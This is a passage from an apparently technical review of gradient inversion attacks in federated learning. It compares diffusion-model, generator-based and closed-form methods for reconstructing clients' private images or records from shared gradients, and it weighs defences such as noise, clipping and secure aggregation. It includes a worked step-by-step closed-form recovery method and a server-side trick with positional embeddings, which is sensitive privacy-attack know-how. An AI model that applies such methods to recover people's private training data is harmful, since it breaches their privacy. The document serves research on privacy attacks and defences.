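An earlier attack from the same group, *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), changes the diffusion model's weights. It adds noise to a public picture and keeps the result as a fixed starting point, which the model turns into an image in six denoising steps, or two for ImageNet. The attack then adjusts the weights to reduce the cosine distance between that image's gradient and g. After 200 rounds, the model should have overfitted to the private image. The attack needs a separate copy of the model for each gradient, much as GIAS tunes a copy of a GAN for each image.

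| Private images | Resolution | *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, PSNR (dB) | Fine-tuned diffusion model, PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 22.67 | 33.62 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 256 × 256 | 13.18 | 25.27 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 256 × 256 | 12.83 | 32.48 |
| LSUN churches | 256 × 256 | 13.18 | 26.03 |
| ImageNet | 512 × 512 | 11.46 | 25.29 |

At 25 dB or more, the output approximates the private image itself. The attack took about 130 seconds to converge on a 256 × 256 image. However, the client model was taken from *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which uses smooth networks that are unusually easy to invert.

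The paper's comparison with other generator attacks is weaker evidence because it sets this attack's results at 512 × 512 beside the others' scores at 64 × 64. It also lists 13.39 dB for GIAS and 17.49 dB for GGL. The GIFD paper gives the reverse, so this paper probably swapped the two. Huang and colleagues later reused these numbers next to their own results on faces.

Meng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that any pretrained diffusion model of the right resolution would do, though one trained on similar pictures might work better. Their main experiments did not test a deliberate mismatch, such as using a model trained on bedrooms to recover faces. Meng, Huang and colleagues changed that assessment in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), where they list dependence on similar data among the fine-tuning attack's weaknesses,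 along with its cost, overfitting and poor recovery of fine detail. They return to guided sampling with fixed-length steps, and again say that the diffusion model can be trained on any dataset.

That claim is plausible when the gradient almost determines the image, because the diffusion model then has little to add, but less plausible when noise hides much of the gradient and the model has to fill the gaps from its own training data.

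### What survives added noise

Both 2024 papers added Gaussian noise to the gradients of CelebA-HQ portraits. The table gives PSNR in decibels. The fine-tuning column used a different client model from the other two, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

| Noise variance | Fine-tuning | Guided, simple nudge | Guided, fixed-length step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.27 | 37.35 | 38.53 |
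| 0.0001 | 20.66 | 24.04 | 28.03 |
| 0.001 | 17.34 | 20.40 | 24.05 |
| 0.01 | 11.67 | 18.41 | 14.97 |
| 0.1 | 10.98 | 16.89 | 9.02 |

For the scores under noise, the researchers compared every intermediate picture with the original and used the best one from each run. A real attacker doesn't have the original and so cannot do this. The choice matters because fine-tuning first produced a smooth, fairly accurate face and then began to reproduce the noise, as untrained generators do when a search runs too long.

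At a variance of 0.01, the fine-tuned model's image differed from the original but still showed a smiling man in glasses. Under heavy noise, the simple nudge also achieved only semantic recovery, keeping broad features such as golden hair, black glasses and a smile. The fixed-length version left faint outlines of the original photograph under a layer of noise, so its output may reveal more about that photograph despite a lower PSNR.

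Neither paper's main experiments include a baseline that replaces the true gradient with a random one. Such a baseline is necessary only for the scores between 10 and 19 dB, not for those above 30 dB. As with GGL's faces, a two-class label cannot account for both glasses and hair colour, so those features probably came from the rest of the gradient.

Huang and colleagues also normalised the gradient before adding noise, and their reported 18.58 dB at a variance of 0.1 looks too good. If the whole gradient has length 1, this noise lets through at most 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 nats of information, or about 7 bits. That could distinguish one picture among about 150, but it seems too little to place every pixel of a face within about 12% of its true brightness. Either the normalisation was looser than the paper's privacy figures imply, or much of the resemblance came from the diffusion model and from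 choosing the best moment.

The privacy guarantee at this noise level is weak. Its privacy parameter is 15.3, which allows one record to change the odds of an outcome by a factor of more than four million. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against differential privacy at stricter settings.

### A test by another team

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, from November 2026, tests DGGI, a diffusion-based attack by Liwen Wu and colleagues. The client model was a ResNet-18 with Sigmoid activations, which suit CI-Net. The table gives SSIM.

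| Images | *Inverting Gradients* | DGGI | CI-Net | DGGI, with noise | CI-Net, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Without a defence, CI-Net's untrained generator beat DGGI's diffusion model on every dataset. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 was added as a defence, DGGI did best only on the X-rays. The diffusion prior therefore did not consistently make this attack more robust to noise.

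Chest X-rays look alike, so a generic one might score fairly well against any patient's scan. DGGI's score fell from 0.76 to 0.11 when the client used the paper's own defence, which adds strong noise at right angles to the gradient. This suggests that the higher score depended on the gradient. However, the lower score doesn't measure how well a generic X-ray would do, because the defended reconstructions looked like noise rather than another patient's X-ray.

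### Cleaning up another attack's output

A diffusion model can also repair the output of an existing attack, and *GUIDE* trains one to correct the particular kind of error the attack introduces. To make training data, the server computes updates from its own surrogate images, runs the attack on those updates, and pairs each rough reconstruction with its original. After training on about 106,000 such pairs, the model can clean up reconstructions of the clients' images.

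The first test used the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the images in a batch using the gradient of a fully connected layer and then searches for pictures with matching features. The private images came from ImageNet's test set and the surrogate pictures from its validation set. The cleaned version blended the outputs of the diffusion model and a convolutional network. On batches of 256 images at 224 × 224 pixels, PSNR rose from 12.35 to 14.78 dB, but LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54.

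DreamSim, which compares pose, layout and shape and is fitted to human judgements, improved from 0.60 to 0.44 (lower is better). *GUIDE* concludes that LPIPS is a poor measure of privacy leakage. Blur may also have worsened LPIPS, because the diffusion model was trained on absolute pixel error, which can smooth away uncertain detail much as squared error does.

The second test applied an attack called ROG to batches of 16 faces after five local passes over the data. ROG finds a 32 × 32 picture and then enlarges it with a general-purpose restoration network. GUIDE replaced that network with its own model, trained on photographs of other people.

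| Private faces | ROG: PSNR (dB) / DreamSim | With GUIDE: PSNR (dB) / DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the surrogate pictures | 17.78 / 0.56 | 19.50 / 0.30 |
| Different dataset (FFHQ) | 16.92 / 0.54 | 18.35 / 0.37 |
| Same dataset, 95% of the update deleted | 16.94 / 0.59 | 19.16 / 0.30 |

The model still helped when the faces came from another dataset, but both datasets contain portraits. For the compressed updates in the last row, the attacker trained a separate version of the model on reconstructions from similarly compressed updates.

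*GUIDE* has no baseline without the true gradient, but its failed reconstructions approximate one. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 ruined the Cocktail Party Attack on batches of eight, the cleaned pictures had a PSNR of 10.4 dB, slightly below the 10.9 dB of the uncleaned ones. Without noise, the cleaned pictures reached 14.8 dB, and the difference of about 4 dB must come from what the original attack had extracted from the gradient.

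The diffusion model cleans the image after the search, so any details it invents are not checked against the shared gradient g. Comparing the cleaned image's gradient with g would be a simple test.

*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) uses a flow-matching denoiser during reconstruction. Flow matching, a method related to diffusion, trains a network to turn noise into images along smooth paths. The denoiser moves candidate reconstructions towards natural images, while gradient matching preserves the details in the gradient.

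### GIDM: when the clients train a diffusion model

Clients may use federated learning to train a diffusion model instead of a classifier. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GIDM*, showed that these gradients also reveal images. For each private picture x₀, the client draws noise ε and a step number t, and sends the gradient of

‖ε − ε_θ(√α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the prediction of the diffusion model, now the client model. The server has no label to infer, but it must find ε and t as well as the picture. It already owns the trained diffusion model, so it needs no outside generator. The attack has two phases.

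1. Search for starting noise from which the trained model generates a picture with the right gradient. This took 5,000 iterations in the published example.
2. Take that picture and adjust its pixels directly for another 1,500 iterations.

Throughout both phases, the attack also adjusts its guesses for ε and t. For t, it keeps a score for every possible step number and uses the step with the highest score. It updates ε only in alternate blocks of 50 iterations.

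The first phase began with an arbitrary face that did not strongly resemble the private one. This face is an informal baseline for what the model produces without the gradient. The search then found the right colours, outline and position, but the hair, face and background still differed even after 10,000 iterations. The second phase made the 128 × 128 picture almost identical to the private one.

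It is striking that the first phase produced only a look-alike, because the diffusion model had trained on the clients' own images, the best training data an attacker could hope for. The model's starting noise also has as many values as the picture, so a limit on the images it can generate is an unlikely explanation. The search more probably stalled or settled on a different picture whose gradient matched well enough.

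Two pixel-space attacks adapted to diffusion models recovered little more than the colours of portraits and bedrooms, even though the researchers gave them the true ε and t. The latent search therefore seems to help mainly by providing a good starting point for the pixels. Its output did not always score better on pixel-based measures than the blurred pictures from these simpler attacks.

Finding the step number t was essential, because a random t gave a result close to random pixels. A random ε still gave a recognisable face, but without the right details. An earlier version, *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (2024), recovered images of only 32 × 32 pixels when t and ε were both unknown.

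## What decides whether each attack works

Published scores for generator attacks range from below 10 dB to above 40 dB, and much of that spread comes from how hard the tests were. Guo and colleagues compared the three routes under six conditions, using one attack for each: GGL for latent-vector optimisation, CI-Net for generator-parameter optimisation and *Learning to Invert* for trained inversion models. The table starts from their findings, adds GIAS and GIFD, which they did not test, and changes the entries that other studies contradict.

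| Condition | GGL | GIAS and GIFD | CI-Net | *Learning to Invert* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Slightly worse | Much worse | Slightly worse on CIFAR-10, much worse on ImageNet | Worse |
| Higher resolution | Little effect | Main tests at 64 × 64 only | Worse | Worse |
| Repeated labels | Little effect if the attacker knows the labels | Worse if they cause labelling errors | Worse | Worse |
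| Well-trained client model | Little effect | GIAS slightly worse | Worse | Conflicting results |
| Client architecture | Little effect | Large effect | Needs Sigmoid | Worse on complicated models |
| Several local steps | Little effect | Low scores for GIAS | No experiment | No experiment |

### Batch size

Fang and colleagues measured how batch size affects reconstruction of 64 × 64 ImageNet images, using ten batches of each size. The table gives average PSNR in decibels.

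| Batch size | *Inverting Gradients* | GGL | GIAS | GIFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| 32 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |

GIFD loses 6.8 dB in total as the batch grows, and more than half of that loss occurs when the batch goes from one image to two. Its lead over the pixel search shrinks from 3.2 dB on single images to 1.7 dB on batches of 32.

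GGL's curve is nearly flat. This could mean that the attack holds up well under difficult conditions, or that it uses so little of the gradient that it loses nothing when the gradient becomes less informative. The single-image scores suggest the second explanation. A single image gives the clearest gradient, and GIFD uses it to reach 20.6 dB, but GGL does no better there than on batches of four. GGL also still produces convincing pictures when random noise replaces the gradient. Even its small decline at 16 and 32 images may come from the search rather than the gradient, because with 32 images CMA-ES has to search 4,096 latent numbers and track about 8.4 million relationships between them.

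On portraits, GIFD's lead over the pixel search fell from 2.1 dB on single images to 0.5 dB on batches of eight, partly because of labelling errors in the larger batches.

Jeon and colleagues found that GIAS did about as well on batches of 32 images as a pixel search did on batches of four. A generator helps with each image separately, so it still helps in a large batch. Batch normalisation statistics describe the whole batch, and in the same experiments they barely helped the attacker at a batch size of 32.

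In the GI-NAS tests, larger batches made little difference to CI-Net on CIFAR-10 but cost it about 6 dB on full-size ImageNet pictures.

### Resolution

A pixel search by Guo and colleagues scored 21.4 dB on single 32 × 32 pictures from CIFAR-100 and 15.8 dB on single 224 × 224 pictures from ImageNet. In tests on resized ImageNet pictures, doubling the resolution hurt the attack more than doubling the batch size did. This is unsurprising, since doubling a picture's width and height quadruples its pixels.

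They also offer a theorem to explain these results. For B images with C colour channels, height H and width W, it limits the reconstruction error to a shrinking term plus one proportional to

√(B × C × H × W)

This bound applies to the combined error over every pixel in the batch, which grows with the square root of the number of pixels even if the error per pixel stays the same. PSNR depends on the error per pixel, so the square root alone does not explain why PSNR falls. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, whereas gradient matching has many local minima.

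The main tests of GIAS and GIFD used 64 × 64 pictures, so their best scores are little evidence of how well they work on full-size photographs. In the GI-NAS comparison, GIAS did far worse on full-size photographs.

### Repeated labels

Images with the same label produce similar gradients, which makes their contributions harder to separate. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient of one CIFAR-10 image with the average gradient of its batch of four. The cosine similarity between them was −0.03 when all four labels differed, 0.74 when two images shared a label and 0.95 when all four did.

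As the number of images with the same label rose from none to four, reconstruction quality fell from 21.7 to 12.1 dB for *Learning to Invert* and from 22.0 to 14.0 dB for the pixel search. The 22.0 dB may be a copying error, because the same study reports identical scores on all three measures for single images. Other results still support the effect. On batches of 32, the pixel search scored 16.7 dB on CIFAR-100 images with no repeated labels but only 12.6 dB on CIFAR-10, where ten classes make repeats unavoidable.

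Jeon and colleagues suggest repeating labels within a batch as a defence against class-conditional generators. A client would choose batches with fewer classes than images, but not too few. If the attacker knows that eight images cover four classes, there are 35 possibilities for how many images belong to each class. If the images cover eight classes or just one, there is only one. Newer methods that infer these counts would weaken the defence.

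### The client model

A well-trained client model usually makes gradient matching harder. With GIAS, Jeon and colleagues saw reconstruction quality drop only slightly, though results varied much more between images. For *Learning to Invert*, the comparison table by Guo and colleagues lists training state as having no effect, but the caption to their detailed scores describes worse reconstructions from better-trained models.

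Researchers also disagree about whether larger client models are harder to attack. Guo and colleagues found that a pixel search did worse at recovering single images from ResNet-50 gradients than batches of 64 from gradients of the smaller ResNet-18, so they advise clients to use complicated networks. Jeon and colleagues chose ResNet-18 because they expected it to be the hardest ResNet to attack. It has the fewest weights, so they reasoned that its gradient would be the least informative. Both effects are plausible, because a larger gradient gives the attacker more equations but a deeper network makes them harder to solve.

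In tests by Fang and colleagues, the size of the attacked network did not by itself predict how well the attacks worked. GIFD did best on a simple convolutional network and worst on VGG-16. It scored about 20 dB on both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although DenseNet-121 has far more layers.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) used a pixel-space attack to find which design details matter. They compared the standard ResNet-18, which applies each convolution before normalisation and activation, with a pre-activation version that differs only in applying it after them.

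When batch normalisation ran in training mode, using the mean and variance of the client's current images, the attack worked on the pre-activation version but failed on the standard one. In inference mode, which uses stored averages, the attack worked on the standard version too. Valadi and colleagues suggest that training mode protects images because the normalisation then depends on the images the attacker is trying to find. They judged success partly by eye, since even their best training-mode reconstructions had an SSIM of only 0.054.

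### Several local steps

To match a FedAvg update, the attacker has to replace F(x) with a simulation of the client's whole training run. Guo and colleagues tested a pixel search on CIFAR-100 with one, two or five passes over the data.

| What the server does | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Simulates the training with the client's exact settings | 11.5–15.2 |
| Simulates it with the wrong settings | 10.9–13.7 |
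| Treats the update as a single gradient | 10.5–11.6 |

The scores in the last row are about what an attacker would get by returning an average picture. Even with the exact settings, the search scored far below the 21.4 dB it reached from the gradient of a single image.

GGL's images looked equally good under FedAvg, for the same reason that batch size hardly affected them. In their comparison, Guo and colleagues also list CI-Net and *Learning to Invert* as sensitive to local steps, but they ran no experiments on either attack. Both are probably sensitive, since they would have to simulate the client's training, but how much is unknown.

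A pretrained generator does not always help. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, clients took two to eight steps on 16 images while fine-tuning a vision transformer with LoRA. The generator-based attack GIAS scored about 11 dB, while two pixel-space attacks scored 13 to 14 dB. GIAS's images were therefore less accurate, though they looked more natural, as its better LPIPS score indicates.

### Defended gradients

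Fang and colleagues tested GIFD against the four defences and settings from the GGL paper. They gave every attack an estimate of what the defence had done, so that all of them, not only GGL, could correct for it. The table gives average PSNR in decibels over 30 pictures.

| Pictures and defence | *Inverting Gradients* | GGL | GIAS | GIFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise | 11.1 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
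| ImageNet, clipping | 16.4 | 12.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, 90% deleted | 12.1 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet, Soteria | 9.2 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 18.3 |
| Faces, noise | 11.3 | 14.9 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Faces, clipping | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Faces, 90% deleted | 12.0 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Faces, Soteria | 9.8 | 15.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |

Clipping and Soteria barely protect clients from GIFD, which scored 20.1 dB on ImageNet and 21.3 dB on faces when clients used no defence. Deleting 90% of the gradient works better, and adding noise is the most effective of the four defences.

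GGL beats GIFD only on faces with noisy gradients, where it leads by 1.2 dB. Fang and colleagues explain that the noise leaves too little information to recover the image pixel by pixel, so a well-formed face from GGL's fixed generator can score best even though it looks quite different from the private one. GIFD and GIAS can move further from the generator's usual images, which also gives them more freedom to fit the noise.

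Jeon and colleagues tested GIAS against increasingly strong defences. With 99% of the gradient deleted, GIAS did about as well as a pixel search given the whole gradient. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, GIAS still did better than a pixel search without noise, but noise of 0.1 removed most of its advantage. The pixel search is a low standard for comparison, since it did poorly in their main test.

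### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Clipping and noise provide differential privacy only if the client first clips each record's gradient to a length of at most C, then adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits how far one record can move the total, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The strength of the guarantee depends on the ratio of the noise to C.

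Noise can ruin a reconstruction without giving a meaningful privacy guarantee. Suppose a client with one image uses two settings common in these experiments, a clipping bound of 4 per layer and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each gradient entry. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise has a total length of about 330 and overwhelms the gradient in an open-ended search. But if the server already has two candidate photographs whose clipped gradients are a distance of 4 apart, it only needs to compare them along the line between those gradients. The noise along that line has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the server can easily tell which photograph the client used.

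The order of clipping and adding noise also matters. The combined defence in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* adds noise first and then clips. It therefore lacks the usual differential privacy guarantee, because nothing limits a record's influence before the noise is added.

Stronger noise makes the reconstructions worse but also lowers the model's test accuracy. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports both effects from complete federated training runs with increasing noise. Jeon and colleagues add that strong noise slows training and makes suitable settings hard to choose. They found that noise protects better with large batches, so a client with small batches needs more of it.

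Secure aggregation hides individual updates without adding noise to the total. Pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel in the sum. If two clients want to report 3 and 5 and share the random number 100, one sends 103 and the other sends −95. The server can compute the total, 8, but not what each client contributed. For an attacker, this resembles a much larger batch. If 100 clients each use four images, the server gets one gradient averaged over 400 images.

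This protection makes the protocol more complicated, requires it to handle clients that disconnect, and prevents the server from checking individual updates for sabotage. It also does not limit what the total reveals, so systems typically combine it with differential privacy, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note. A malicious server can still get around it. In LOKI, an attack that Guo and colleagues describe, the server sends each client different convolutional filters so that it can separate their contributions.

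### When clients share only LoRA gradients

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained model's weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 384 × 384 matrix with 147,456 weights, a correction of rank 16 has only 12,288. A server that receives gradients only for the correction has fewer constraints on the private image than one that receives gradients for the full matrix.

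The weight-fitting attack by Guo and colleagues worked on such clients at low resolution but failed on full-size ImageNet pictures. PSNR differed by less than 2 dB between single CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, but the difference in LPIPS was clearer, with 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet.

Resolution does not explain all the results. The study's summary counts the 64 × 64 CelebA faces among the successes, but they scored only 10.3 dB, lower than the much larger ImageNet pictures. Larger vision transformers leaked more than smaller ones, probably because they have more LoRA weights to share.

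*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026) builds on GIAS and attributes part of the difficulty to missing position information. A vision transformer adds a set of numbers, called a positional embedding, to each patch to encode its position in the image. Ordinary LoRA training leaves these embeddings fixed, so clients share no gradients for them. The LoRA gradients sum contributions from all patches, which helps explain why some reconstructions have misplaced patches.

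In this attack, the server specifies a model with trainable positional embeddings in every transformer block. Each embedding belongs to one position, so its gradient shows how the loss depends on that part of the image. The attack then runs GIAS, also matching the gradients of these embeddings. The table gives PSNR in decibels for single images and one training step.

| Images | Resolution | GIAS | GIAS with added embeddings |
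|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| CelebA faces | 128 × 128 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 64 × 64 | 9.0 | 20.8 |

The generator and the new gradients seem to work best together. Adding the embeddings raised one pixel-space attack's score by only 1.6 dB and lowered another's by 0.7 dB. The attack still worked when the rank was reduced to 16, and the embeddings still added 10.7 dB. On batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the embeddings raised GIAS's score from 12.1 to 21.0 dB, but the gain was much smaller for batches of 16 and 32. Under FedAvg, the gain was 2 to 3 dB.

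These results depend on whether the server may choose such a model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* treats the server as honest but curious because the server announces the architecture before training and follows the protocol. The paper reports that the embeddings improve the model's performance, which would give clients a reason to accept them. Under the stricter definition in *Inverting Gradients*, an honest-but-curious server may not alter the architecture to help an attack. With ordinary LoRA, GIAS scored only 0.7 dB more than the better of the two pixel-space attacks.

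### Closed-form recovery without a generator

Some attacks calculate the training images directly, without an image prior. Earlier versions often relied on a malicious server. *Robbing the Fed*, for example, inserts a layer whose neurons switch on at different levels of image brightness. If only one image falls between two neighbouring levels, subtracting the gradients of the two neurons isolates that image. Guo and colleagues ran this attack with 1,000 levels and recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images exactly from a single batch.

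The September 2026 attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi can work without changing the model. It relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron contributes nothing to an image's gradient when the image doesn't activate it.

1. Divide each first-layer neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. If only one image activated the neuron, the result is that image.
2. Test each result by computing the bias gradient it should produce under every possible label. A genuine image matches the shared gradient under its correct label, while a mixture of images matches under none.
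3. Compute the genuine images' contributions to the whole first-layer gradient and subtract them.
4. Return to step 1, since some neurons that several images activated may now have only one left.

For example, suppose images A and B have one pixel each, with values of 0.2 and 0.8. Only A activates the first neuron, whose weight and bias gradients are −0.10 and −0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives A's value of 0.2. Both images activate the second neuron, whose gradients are 0.20 and 0.1, and the same division gives 2, which is not a valid pixel value. But A contributed −0.04 and −0.2 to those gradients. Subtracting these contributions leaves 0.24 and 0.3, and dividing those gives B's value of 0.8.

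It passively recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The recovered images are exact and have their correct labels, and step 2 confirms them without the originals. GIFD reaches only 13.8 dB on batches of 32 and has no such check.

However, this attack works only if the client model begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU and the client sends the gradient of a single FedSGD step. The convolutional networks and vision transformers that generator attacks usually target do not begin with such a layer. The experiments used a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer neurons, and the passive tests used random first-layer weights, as at the start of training. Noise would probably also stop the process quickly, because each subtraction depends on exact earlier results.

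The attack first recovers images unlike the rest of their batch, such as unusually dark photographs, because they tend to activate neurons that few other images activate. It may never recover more typical images.

### The dispute over practical risk

Guo and colleagues conclude that generator attacks pose a minimal threat, because each type depends on something an attacker may not have: a suitable pretrained generator, a client that uses Sigmoid, or an auxiliary dataset. They advise clients to avoid Sigmoid, use complex networks and large batches, take several local steps, and check the model for tampering, and they argue that clients who do this need not worry about current attacks.

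Attack researchers have tried to remove these dependencies one at a time. CI-Net and GI-NAS need no pretrained generator, GIFD can reconstruct pictures in styles its generator never saw, and *Learning to Invert* can work with a few hundred auxiliary pictures. But these advances belong to different attacks, and CI-Net still needs Sigmoid, while GIFD still needs a generator that covers the clients' classes. None of them has been shown to recover large batches almost exactly from an ordinary trained network without outside data.

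The Sigmoid requirement may also be easy to satisfy, because in many systems the server chooses the client model. Advising clients to avoid Sigmoid helps only if they can influence that choice or refuse to take part.

Valadi and colleagues are also sceptical, at least about attacks without learned priors. They ran a pixel-space attack on modern ImageNet classifiers, using single 224 × 224 images and giving the attacker the correct labels. Only Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced it to noise. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the usual mode.

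One experiment tested whether the search or the gradient was at fault by following a straight path from random noise to the private image. At each point, it compared a step towards the private image with ten random steps of the same length to see whether the step towards the image reduced the matching loss more than any of the others. For the detectors in training mode, at least one random step reduced the loss more at around 90% of points or more, so a search starting from noise had almost no indication of which direction led to the image.

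Valadi and colleagues also tested how much prior knowledge could help by starting the search from the private image mixed with noise. On CIFAR-10 versions of three classifiers, the result was only as good as the starting point. They take this as evidence that a prior can help only as far as the gradient contains the necessary information. But a pixel search can drift away from natural images after a good start, while a generator restricts every candidate. If many images fit the gradient, that restriction can rule out some of the false ones. The experiment therefore does not set an upper limit for generator attacks, and the study excludes learned priors from its conclusions.

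For each setting, the researchers tested one image, which they chose because it seemed vulnerable. This makes the failed attacks more convincing, but they chose the ImageNet image using Swin-T, which may have favoured attacks on that model. They also warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical-imaging systems, which use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, much like the settings they found vulnerable.

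Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that someone might be able to reconstruct patient information from the shared weights, and the project ended without an extension. The pilot used tabular patient data, so the weaknesses of image generators are little reason to think it was safe. Networks for such data often begin with a fully connected layer, and the passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a full batch of 64 tabular records.
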